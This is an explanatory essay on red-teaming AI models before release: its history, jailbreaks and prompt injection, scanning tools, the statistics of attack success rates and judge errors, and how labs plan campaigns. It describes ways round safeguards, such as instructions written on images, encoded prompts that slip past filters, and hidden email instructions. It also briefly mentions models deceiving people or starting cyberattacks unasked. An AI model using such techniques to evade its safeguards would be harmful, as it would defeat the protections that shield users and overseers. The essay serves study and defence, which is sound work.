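# Red-teaming before AI model releases, and how portfolio projects compare with it

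## What red-teaming means, and why people build projects around it

Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its failures before others do. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind red-team new models before releasing them, using both their own staff and outsiders they pay or invite. The companies want to learn what harmful help a determined person could get from a model and whether its protections hold. People who hope to do this work for a living often run a small exercise of the same kind on their own and publish it for employers to see.

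### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's own forces and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the same colours in the Cold War simulations it ran for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. The US military was using "red team" as a formal term by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified computer systems, and the wider security industry later adopted the practice. In that industry, red-teaming has a fairly settled meaning: people with hacking skills try to break into a particular network by the means a real intruder would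 use.

In AI, the term took on a looser meaning. Microsoft founded an AI red team in 2018, which at first looked for ordinary security holes and ways to fool older kinds of machine-learning model (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2024). By October 2023 the term covered "any program that lets users test tools" to see which prompts (the inputs users send to a model) bring out bad answers, so participants didn't need to be hackers (Axios, *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out*, 2023).

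### The vocabulary of an attack

Safeguards are everything that keeps a model from giving harmful help: the refusals it learned in training, rules about who gets access, monitoring, and classifiers. A classifier is a separate AI system that reads a conversation and blocks or reroutes it if it looks dangerous. For example, Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners may use it. When Fable 5's classifiers detect cybersecurity work, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. These details come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. A system card is a lab's report on the tests it ran on a model before release, and this one is more than 300 pages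 long.

A jailbreak is an input or method that gets past a model's safeguards. For instance, Microsoft's red team tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal acts, but often complied when the instructions were written on an image.

Prompt injection means instructions meant to override those the model should obey, often hidden in a web page, file or email that it reads. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises a person's email. A scammer sends that person a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant mistakes them for its real instructions and shows the person a malicious link. The user is the victim of an injection like this one, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker.

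A judge then decides whether the attack worked. The judge may be a person, another model, or a very simple program that searches the reply for a stock refusal phrase. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge's verdict is only a stand-in, often a poor one, for whether the reply was in fact harmful.

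### Three activities that share the name

In an open-ended attack, testers try something, watch how the model responds and change their approach, without knowing beforehand what they will find. While testing GPT-4o's speech features, OpenAI's outside testers found cases where the model answered in an unintended imitation of the user's voice. Testers working from a list of questions written in advance would probably not have looked for that.

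A benchmark test sends a fixed list of prompts to each model and scores the replies by the same rule. The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes red-teaming, which is dynamic and adversarial, from benchmarks, which use fixed inputs. A fixed list makes models easy to compare, and a lab can rerun it on every new version. But it can only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues made "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" one of their eight lessons. Scores also can't be compared fairly across versions if the developer trained the newer model on data that happened to include the test prompts, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out.

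Dangerous-capability evaluation, by contrast, measures what a model could do without safeguards in areas such as cyberattack or biology. The tester isn't trying to defeat safeguards and would prefer to test without them. Despite its name, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team does this work. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) describes a team that investigates whether models can design bioweapons, orchestrate massive cyberattacks or improve themselves.

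Anthropic's June 2026 system card mostly separates these activities. It has one section on the model's cyberattack abilities, another on attempts to break the cyber safeguards (by Anthropic's own red-teamers, a bug bounty and the UK's AI Security Institute, among others), and a third on how the model answers harmful requests. But the card also reports a result on an "Agent Red Teaming benchmark". Automation is responsible for much of this overlap. When one model writes the attacks and another judges them, red-teaming becomes hard to distinguish from benchmarking, as Chouldechova and colleagues note. Red-teaming is also hard to separate from capability testing. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop of testers, academics and officials that people often use the two terms interchangeably.

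### The dispute over the label

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". It described this testing as often done in a controlled environment and with the developer, and usually by dedicated red teams using adversarial methods. The flaws might range from discriminatory answers to unforeseen behaviour or a risk of misuse. The order is no longer in force, but Majumdar and colleagues offered a nearly identical working definition in 2025.

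Feffer, Sinha and colleagues approved of the aim but found the wording "strikingly vague". It didn't specify which risks red-teaming can catch, who besides the developer should take part, what resources they should have, how to report the results, or whether red-teaming is enough. They then examined 104 research papers and six exercises, including OpenAI's on GPT-4, Microsoft's on Bing Chat and two by Anthropic, and found no agreed meaning of red-teaming in either the papers or the exercises. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release. In others, crowdworkers or conference visitors had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and some kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. All six exercises found problem behaviour, but only three led to published examples, and none led a developer to withhold the model. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to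 every safety concern verges on "security theater", meaning testing done for show.

Some of that evidence is weaker than it sounds. A developer that finds a flaw, fixes it and then releases the model has used red-teaming properly, and the survey covered only what companies chose to disclose. The finding that the term is used loosely has held up better. In November 2026, Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found that what testers were told varied along thirteen dimensions. The instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories, so two tests of the same system for the same harm could have almost nothing in common.

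They also measured whether this matters by rewriting the instructions from five real exercises to name different risks at different levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five target models. Although only the instructions changed, success rates were higher when they included examples of harm and lower when they defined harm. The attacker was a program, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown. Still, the result makes it harder to treat "we red-teamed it" as a measurement.

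Practitioners also disagree about what red-teaming is. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets, and found that a person's discipline shaped whether they saw the task as exploring a model or as sorting its answers into categories. Most participants in the CSET workshop thought that red-teaming has to involve adversarial methods, but some red-teamers and researchers elsewhere disagree. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users, such as a person in distress who turns to a chatbot, because a model can harm people who were not attacking it. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red-teaming has shrunk from questioning a whole plan to hunting for flaws in a finished model. They add that the hunt is merely a performance if nobody tracks and fixes the flaws it finds.

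The usual reply is that different goals need different methods, so we should expect variety. Ahmad and colleagues list four goals OpenAI has for outside red-teamers: to discover new risks, stress-test safeguards, bring in specialist knowledge, and provide an independent view. A physician who checks medical answers and a program that tries thousands of variations on a known attack serve different goals. CSET similarly notes that a company with a commercial product may worry mostly about false or banned content, while a national-security body cares about society-wide harm. Critics also grant that the practice works. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues wrote that in all six exercises, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

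This is a good defence of the variety, but it does little to address the worry that the word gives false comfort. Red-teaming can prove that a system has weaknesses but not that there are none, so CSET advises treating the results as a snapshot under particular conditions. Any claim based on those results therefore has to state the conditions: what the testers attacked, who they were, how long they had and what they were looking for. Micah Zenko, who wrote a general book on red teams, gave AI testers much the same advice in IEEE Spectrum: "Be clear on reasoning, scope, intent, and learning outcomes."

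### Why people build projects of their own

A portfolio project is a red-teaming exercise that an individual builds and publishes to show employers their skill. Typically, the builder runs a scanning tool against a model and writes up which attacks succeeded.

Job advertisements explain much of the appeal of red-teaming projects. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), a vacancy with a salary of $320,000 to $405,000, requires experience in jailbreaking models and building test frameworks for language models, as well as "a public body of work" such as blog posts or disclosed bug-bounty reports (outsiders' accounts of flaws they found, usually for a reward). Trajectory Labs, a start-up that tests products for the leading labs, lists successful jailbreaks of those labs' models first among the essential requirements in its *AI Red Teamer* advertisement, and also values entries in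 jailbreaking competitions. Newcomers have few ways to build such a record other than through their own projects. In *5 AI Security Projects That Will Get You Hired in 2026*, cloudsecurityguy (2026) tells readers to stop collecting certificates and cites vacancies that ask for specific testing tools, including PyRIT, Promptfoo and Garak.

BlueDot Impact's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* has the most direct testimony from employers. BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, talked to hiring managers in government, non-profits and frontier AI companies, and reports that they all called an excellent project one of the strongest hiring signals. However, BlueDot also offers a guided project course, so it has an interest in recommending projects, and the managers were talking about AI safety projects in general. BlueDot adds that a project is a quick way to learn the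 work and a low-commitment way to find out whether one likes it. It advises people who already have a strong portfolio to just apply for jobs.

The word "excellent" matters there. In the vacancy, Anthropic also asks for a track record of discovering new kinds of attack, and a project that reruns old ones would not help show that.

In one sense, such a project reflects what labs do if its builder uses the same methods. This is easy to argue, since Microsoft's own red team relies heavily on PyRIT, software that the company gives away and a student can run. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn against using such tools to take people out of the process. They say people still have to decide which risks matter and design attacks on the whole product around the model.

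It could also mean that the project uses the same skills as the job. Someone who attacks an old model that no lab will release again might still learn to write sound test code and to distrust a judge's verdicts.

It could also mean that the project yields evidence of the same quality, good enough to help a lab decide on a release. This is the most demanding reading, and neither skill nor the right tools guarantee such evidence. Someone who finds one new jailbreak has shown real ability but still can't say how often the model fails. Someone else may send ten thousand prompts through a lab's own software without a single success, but that result mainly shows that those particular prompts don't work.

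## How a typical portfolio project works and what its score measures

In most portfolio projects, the builder picks a target, sends it a batch of attack prompts, has a judge grade the replies and reports the attack success rate. Many builders then add a filter and run the batch again to show an improvement. Free software can do nearly all of this, so getting a score is easy, but interpreting it takes more care.

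### From a target to a score

The target is usually a public model the builder pays to use, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), or a small chatbot made for the exercise. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a beginner's tutorial from the software company Red Hat, starts with an office chatbot built on an open-weight model and shows readers how to scan it on hardware they already own.

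The next step is to gather attack prompts, often from public collections such as HarmBench, which has 400 harmful requests in its test set. A fixed list like this is called a static test set. Software can then alter each prompt, for example by translating it, rephrasing it or encoding the text so that a filter built for plain English misses it. This can turn one request into five or even a hundred prompts.

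The program then sends the prompts, stores the replies and passes them to the judge, whose verdicts give the attack success rate.

To demonstrate a defence, the builder adds a classifier to filter either incoming messages or the target's replies, then repeats the attacks. The fall in the attack success rate is the filter's apparent benefit. The builder also needs to test the filter on harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would reduce the success rate to zero.

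### garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

The three tools that the job advertisements mention cover different stretches of this loop.

garak comes closest to doing the whole thing with one command. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares it to nmap, a standard program for scanning computer networks. A "generator" connects it to the target, "probes" supply the attack prompts, "buffs" alter them, and "detectors" check each reply for the particular failure that the probe was looking for. There are more than 190 probes. By default garak runs every active one, asks for five replies to each prompt and prints a line per probe with the number of acceptable replies out of the total, such as 840 out of 840. Most beginners will meet it as a static test, although some of its probes now adapt to the target.

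NVIDIA maintains garak together with outside contributors. It's free, and its version number had reached 0.18.0 by December 2026.

PyRIT is more of a toolkit. Microsoft divides it into datasets of prompts, converters that alter them, targets, scorers that grade the replies, a memory that keeps the records, and "attacks" that combine the other parts. An attack can be a single message or a long conversation in which a second model reads each reply and writes the next message. That makes the second model an adaptive attacker, meaning a person or program that changes its attack according to how the target responds. In an August 2025 interview for Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, two members of Microsoft's AI red team explained that a person can edit an attack before PyRIT sends it and can decide the final score.

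Microsoft's AI red team still builds PyRIT, with help from volunteers. It had reached version 1.2.1 by December 2026, according to the package's public listing (Microsoft, *PyRIT*). It now includes a command-line scanner and a browser interface, which narrow the gap in convenience between it and garak. Microsoft (2025) also built its commercial AI Red Teaming Agent on PyRIT. Some older tutorials link to a code repository that Microsoft has since replaced.

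Promptfoo focuses on finished applications, such as a shop's customer-service bot, and generates attacks to suit each one. The company's *Top Open Source AI Red-Teaming and Fuzzing Tools in 2025* contrasts this approach with garak's broad library of probes and PyRIT's finer control for researchers. Promptfoo lists its own product first in that comparison, but its descriptions of the other two fit their documentation.

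OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was buying Promptfoo, which is now part of OpenAI but remains open source under the MIT licence. OpenAI's developer guide, *Red teaming*, refers readers to the tool. Companies with a large stake in AI models now maintain all three tools. This is less of a concern because anyone can read the code, but a builder who tests an OpenAI model with Promptfoo should mention that OpenAI owns it.

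### Three public projects

*Responsible AI Model Evaluations* (Naik, 2026) describes the most substantial of the three projects. Naik tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in nine runs between April 10 and May 22, 2026. (The subtitle calls it a nine-week study, but those dates span six weeks.) Each model in a run received 400 attack prompts and 100 harmless ones from RedBench, which merges 37 public collections into a set of 29,362 prompts. The two judges were a program that looks for fixed text patterns and Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Some models missed some runs, so the study covered 53 combinations of model and run, or 26,500 evaluations, and recorded 1,269 successful attacks.

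These figures look like real measurements. Multiplying each percentage in Naik's run-by-run results by 400 prompts and adding the products gives exactly 1,269 successful attacks, and Naik has published the code and logs. The overall attack success rate is 1,269 out of 21,200 attack prompts, or 6.0%. Dividing by all 26,500 evaluations would give 4.8%, which is too low because 5,300 of those evaluations were harmless requests.

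Some of the conclusions are less reliable than the data. Naik ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash as the hardest model to attack, with an average attack success rate of 3.79%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 4.00%, but this lead comes entirely from averaging different runs for each model. Flash's average includes the April 17 run, when most of the models had unusually low rates, and Opus 4.7 wasn't added until a week later. In the five runs that included both, attacks succeeded 81 times against Flash and 80 times against Opus 4.7, out of 2,000 each. The two models differ much more on the harmless prompts, of which Flash wrongly refused 16% on average and Opus 4.7 about 1%.

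Naik's most alarming finding concerns long conversations. In each run, Naik put 5% of the attack prompts, or 20 per model, through ten turns and measured how fast the failure rate rose. The fastest rise in the study was GPT-4o Mini's on May 22, at 1.67 percentage points per turn. That adds up to 15 points over the nine steps from the first turn to the last, or three conversations out of 20. Three other models rose by 1.11 points per turn on the same day, or two conversations out of 20 each. Naik called this a watershed, but with so few conversations it could easily be chance.

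According to Naik's dashboard, *Model Evaluation for Responsible AI*, every model received the same safety instructions before the test, so the scores describe the models with those instructions in place. The dashboard includes a sensible disclaimer that RedBench results are not a full measure of safety in use. Naik reports no comparison of the project's judges with human graders. This omission matters more than usual because Haiku comes from the company that made three of the seven models, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judges can favour output from their own model.

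The 618-prompt page, *LLM red teaming with measurable attack success and defense lift*, shows an attack success rate of 27.4%, 11 critical findings and a 41% "defense lift" after a patch. These figures are almost certainly illustrative. The model under test has the invented name "claude-like-agent-v0.4", the introduction describes a "portfolio demo", and the page ends by advising readers to connect the dashboard to a test program and publish the results. The attack success rate is also impossible with 618 prompts, since 169 successes would give 27.3% and 170 would give 27.5%.

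It has some merit as a template because it groups attacks by scenario, such as a hostile support document that an assistant reads, and calls for results before and after a defence. But "41% lift" is a poor way to report a defence. If 27.4% of attacks worked before the patch, about 16%, or roughly one in six, would still work after a 41% reduction.

*Attack the system before someone else does* describes the full loop better than either of the others, but its status is "Planned · README only", so only a description exists. The plan is to send 500 attacks to two chatbots from the same portfolio, install filters, send 500 attacks again, and check 1,000 legitimate requests for wrongful blocks. In the description, attack success falls from 41% to 4%, with 1.2% of legitimate requests blocked, but the 4% is a goal, even though it is presented as a result.

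Both pages disclose that they are mock-ups, which are a reasonable way to plan. But a visitor who skims would see three attack success rates, and only Naik's came from attacking a model.

### What a clean result can rule out

If a builder sends 50 prompts and none makes the model fail, the true failure rate could still be above zero. It is more useful to estimate how high that rate could be before a result of no failures in 50 prompts would be surprising.

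If each prompt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 50 prompts with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%, so a model that fails on one prompt in 18 could still pass. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 50 prompts about 60% of the time. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 prompts with no failures.

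Like some student projects, *Responsible AI Bench* from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tests each model with 50 adversarial prompts on content the model is supposed to refuse. Fifty prompts are enough to distinguish a model that refuses half of them from one that refuses nearly all, but too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 4%.

The same caution applies when some attacks succeed. If 6% of 400 prompts succeed, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4% to 9%. In Naik's data, the success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 4.5% (18 successes) on May 8 to 7.25% (29 successes) on May 16. The second run used a fresh draw of prompts, and chance could account for the increase, so the model may not have become worse.

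All of this depends on the word "independent". Five replies to one prompt are not five independent tests, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Five encodings of one request are also related. If a project makes 500 attacks by encoding 100 requests in five ways, and nothing succeeds, the formula gives a bound of 0.6% for 500 prompts but 3.0% for 100. The right answer lies somewhere between, depending on how alike the versions are, and a careful builder would report both counts. (A project that counts a request as broken if any of several attempts works is measuring a different quantity again, one that rises with the number of attempts.)

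### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far this section has assumed a perfect judge. Real judges miss some harmful replies and flag some safe ones, and wrongly flagging safe replies distorts the score more when most replies are safe.

Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It flags 100 of 1,000 replies, so the reported attack success rate is 10%. The best estimate is that about 59 of the replies are harmful, because the judge would then flag 53 of those and 47 of the 941 safe replies. The true attack success rate is therefore about 5.9%, and nearly half the reported successes are false alarms.

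The general formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form that suits a failure rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe replies it flags. In the example, (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.059.

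A judge whose accuracy sounds respectable can do badly by this measure. In the Talk Python interview, Roman Lutz, an engineer on Microsoft's red team, warned that "the last thing you want is something like an 80% accurate score". If a judge is right 80% of the time on both harmful and safe replies, and the target actually fails on 2% of attacks, the judge will report a failure rate of about 21%.

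To use the formula, the builder needs the judge's error rates, which can be estimated by labelling a sample of replies by hand and comparing those labels with the judge's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval for the true rate that allows for uncertainty in both the attack results and the labelled sample. Suppose the judge flags 40 of 400 replies, and the builder has estimated from 100 harmful and 100 safe replies that it classifies 90% of harmful replies and 95% of safe ones correctly. The interval for the true rate runs from zero to about 11%.

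Sending more prompts barely narrows the interval. Even with an unlimited number, it would still run from zero to about 10%, because the main uncertainty is whether the judge's false-positive rate is 5% or, say, 9%. Labelling 500 safe replies instead of 100 narrows the interval to roughly 2% to 10%, so extra time is best spent reading and labelling replies by hand.

The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the formula's denominator, which shrinks as the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates approach each other. If those rates are 60% and 40%, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies sampling errors by five.

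A judge can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge for AI agents that handle customers' transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. When such a judge reports zero failures, there is no count to correct. If it caught 20% of harmful replies, a clean result on 50 prompts would be compatible with a true rate as high as 29%, rather than 5.8% for a judge that caught them all. The paper goes further, concluding that without separate human labels, a judge's report of zero failures sets no upper limit on the true rate.

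*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on two sets of replies, using the same underlying model for the five judges that need one. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the reply answers each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set, with a false-positive rate of 5.8%. So the judge in the worked example is about as good as the best in Mu's comparison.

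The second set left out refusals and kept the harder cases, in which the model had given a substantive reply. The JailbreakBench judge, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, was right on 85.5% of these cases. But it raised many false alarms, as only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were successful attacks. Mu's data are all in English, and each set came from the developers of one of the judges, so the exact ranking may not carry over to other attacks.

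*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The study ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and collected 6,642 human labels. On a balanced sample, four widely used judges did little better than chance. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which removed most plain refusals, so the result doesn't show that judges can't recognise a refusal. But the difficult cases that remained are the ones that decide an attack success rate. In one comparison, the attack that looked strongest before correction for judge errors became the weakest after it. That attack tries many variations and keeps the reply most likely to count as harmful, so it also picks up replies that the judge wrongly flags.

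Adding a second judge may not be enough, because judges in the same audit sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong according to the human labels. In Naik's pair of judges, a match by the text-pattern program always overrides Haiku, so Haiku can't correct the program's false alarms.

These results cast doubt on Naik's 6.0%. If Naik's judges had a false-positive rate of 5.8%, the corrected rate would be close to zero. Their false-positive rate was probably lower, since most of the replies were presumably plain refusals, which are easy to classify correctly. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 90%, the corrected rate would be 5.6%. Without human labels, there is no way to tell which corrected rate is more accurate.

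A judge's error rates also change with the model under test. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems actually fail on half of all attacks, and a judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, their measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found such variation in practice, across both models and attacks. A project that ranks models therefore needs a labelled sample from each.

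Builders who do have labels could copy *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for them. It reports the raw rate first and then the corrected rate to check how much the judge's errors might matter, so readers who disagree with the correction can still see the raw rate.

### Errors that no interval repairs

An interval accounts for random sampling error, and the correction accounts for a judge's known error rates, but neither helps if the project measures the wrong thing.

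The prompts may not resemble what a real attacker would send. An attack success rate is an average over a list of prompts, so it depends on what the list contains. In Naik's study, attacks seeking information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons succeeded 35% of the time, while the rate in the privacy categories stayed below 2%. A list split equally between these two would give a rate of about 18% from the same models, three times Naik's overall figure. A real attacker would concentrate on whatever works rather than spread effort evenly over 22 categories. Direct comparisons between fixed lists and skilled human attackers are covered later.

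Some prompts labeled harmful aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a well-known set of 160 prompts that were supposed to break AI companies' usage rules. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of them were counted as successes without any jailbreak. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, wouldn't break it in two, and would be borderline in seven. A model that answers such questions gets a worse score but isn't more dangerous. Adding more prompts of the same kind would make the score more precise without correcting this error.

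Public prompts also carry the risk that a model or filter was trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested this on filters, using 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter on the public prompts, scored 91.0% on them and 33.8% on the new ones. Nemotron-Safety-8B's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 24.1%.

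Contamination is one explanation, but the study can't isolate it. The public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones placed the request in a context that disguised it, so they would probably have been harder even for a filter that had never seen either set. Either way, if a portfolio builder chooses a filter because it blocks HarmBench prompts and then tests it on HarmBench prompts, a fall from 41% to 4% shows only that the filter handles HarmBench. Testing it on newly written attacks that weren't used in any decision about the filter would give a fairer estimate.

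The last problem is how to define "success". Mu explains that a judge can't just look for a stock refusal, because a model may not refuse but still give an answer that is useless, either off topic or too vague to act on. StrongReject, another of the judges in Mu's comparison, tries to fix this by scoring non-refusals on how specific and convincing they are. It came second to JADES on both sets of replies.

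A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. Even the human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* recorded whether the model had tried to comply, so code that wouldn't run, or instructions that would fail in practice, could still count as harmful. That is defensible in a study of refusals, because a model that tries to help with an attack has failed to refuse, even if its help is poor. But it's the wrong measure of how much the model would help an attacker, and the paper cites earlier research in which a large share of supposed jailbreaks turned out to be made up or useless in practice. An expert has to check the content to find out which ones would work, and a lone builder can't safely do this in the most dangerous subjects.

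## How labs plan a campaign: scope, testers, access and time

Before anyone writes an attack, a lab has to decide which harms to look for, who will look for them, which version of the model the testers will use and how long they will have. OpenAI uses the word "campaign" for one planned round of testing with its own scope.

Ahmad and colleagues' November 2024 white paper is still the fullest public account of how a lab plans a red-teaming campaign. It came out when o1 was OpenAI's newest model, and some of it is now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on September 3, shows how much of the method the company still follows.

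### Deciding what to look for

A campaign starts with open questions about the model and with a threat model, a structured account of who might use the model to cause harm and how. Ahmad and colleagues summarize this as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Each area of testing then has its own questions. In cybersecurity, for example, testers might ask whether the model makes an attack faster or cheaper, or lets someone with less expertise carry it out. OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the early test results and expect certain abilities to have improved. Outside experts then narrow these priorities or add to them.

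OpenAI's threat models for GPT-6 Astra are much more specific than the 2024 paper, which gives only broad areas and sample questions. In biology, OpenAI considers a novice trying to make a known pathogen and an expert trying to create a new one. Its staff wrote three detailed novice scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker, and use them to test the safeguards. The details could help a real attacker, so OpenAI showed them only to selected outsiders. In cybersecurity, the catastrophes it plans for are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. It also considers cyberattacks that the model might start without being asked.

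The threat model affects what counts as a finding. OpenAI expects that someone building a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about one bad answer getting past one layer of protection. Its main concern is reusable attacks, above all universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that unlocks most or all tasks in a forbidden area. OpenAI prioritizes a task-specific jailbreak, which unlocks one task, only if that task is an important step towards severe harm.

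OpenAI applied similar reasoning when it hired four private firms to attack Astra's safeguards. It first checked whether a jailbreak unlocked behaviour that its policies forbid, then how much the jailbreak damaged the model's abilities, since an attacker gains little from a model that can no longer do the work. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met these criteria. This is encouraging, but they may still have got some harmful answers. The passage reporting the result leaves out the firms' names and how long they had.

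Microsoft's red team plans its work around the product. In their paper on more than 100 Microsoft products, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with what a system can do and where people will use it, then working backwards from the damage a failure could cause to the attacks that might cause it. The same weakness can be trivial in a creative-writing assistant and serious in a tool that summarises patients' records. Some weaknesses are outside the model. One video-processing product had a vulnerability in an outdated piece of media software, which testers could not have found by prompting the model alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that real attackers tend to use simple methods, and that several small weaknesses across a system can add up to a serious one.

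OpenAI tests models both with and without their safeguards. The four firms attacked Astra and its safeguards together, but OpenAI's main jailbreak scores for Astra come from tests of the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in public use. Those scores therefore don't measure how often an attack on the finished product would work.

### Choosing the testers

Which testers a lab needs depends on the questions it wants answered. Ahmad and colleagues report that for GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized people who knew about natural science, cybersecurity and the ways a model might seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it needed people who understood misinformation and bias in pictures. Testers may also need to vary in language, country, age and education.

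A lab's own staff can start testing earliest and see the most. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes Newton Cheng of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team launching a thousand copies of a model in late 2024, each told to hack a simulated target. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the private rules behind its safeguards. Internal teams are also useful when legal or commercial secrecy keeps outsiders away, but they can't offer an independent view.

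Subject experts bring knowledge that the lab may lack. Scientists helped OpenAI judge how well the o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments. Ahmad and colleagues expect such judgements to need more expertise as models improve. They also mention two drawbacks of using outsiders. Some testers have to read disturbing material for hours, so a lab should offer fair pay, informed consent and mental-health support. Experts who see a model early may also gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

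Specialist firms now do much of the outside work. Gray Swan, which the Carnegie Mellon professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter founded in 2023, runs the Arena, a website where people compete to break models for prize money. Forbes' translated profile of the company, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, puts the site's membership at about 15,000, and Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* now puts it at more than 23,000. One competitor, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, took part in more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. Gray Swan uses the competitors' attacks to train Shade, an AI agent that attacks models automatically, and Cygnal, a filter it sells to businesses.

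According to Forbes, Gray Swan appears in 11 system cards for leading models. OpenAI was its first customer, and Kolter, a Gray Swan founder, has sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation since 2024, where he chairs the committee that oversees the safety of major releases. His role there makes Gray Swan a less independent tester, though it doesn't make the firm's measurements wrong.

Other testers focus on one kind of danger. Irregular tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and fraud, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it, according to Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*. SecureBio, a non-profit, tests for biological risks. METR and Apollo Research mostly study what models can do on their own and whether they deceive people, so their work is closer to dangerous-capability evaluation than to attacks on safeguards.

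Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks safeguards and also measures abilities with the safeguards off. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had given them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) examines whether the models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, could break into a realistic company network. AISI warns that the results don't describe the versions the public uses. Government institutes sometimes work through the private firms. In April 2025, the US AI Safety Institute joined AISI as a judge of a contest on Gray Swan's Arena, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

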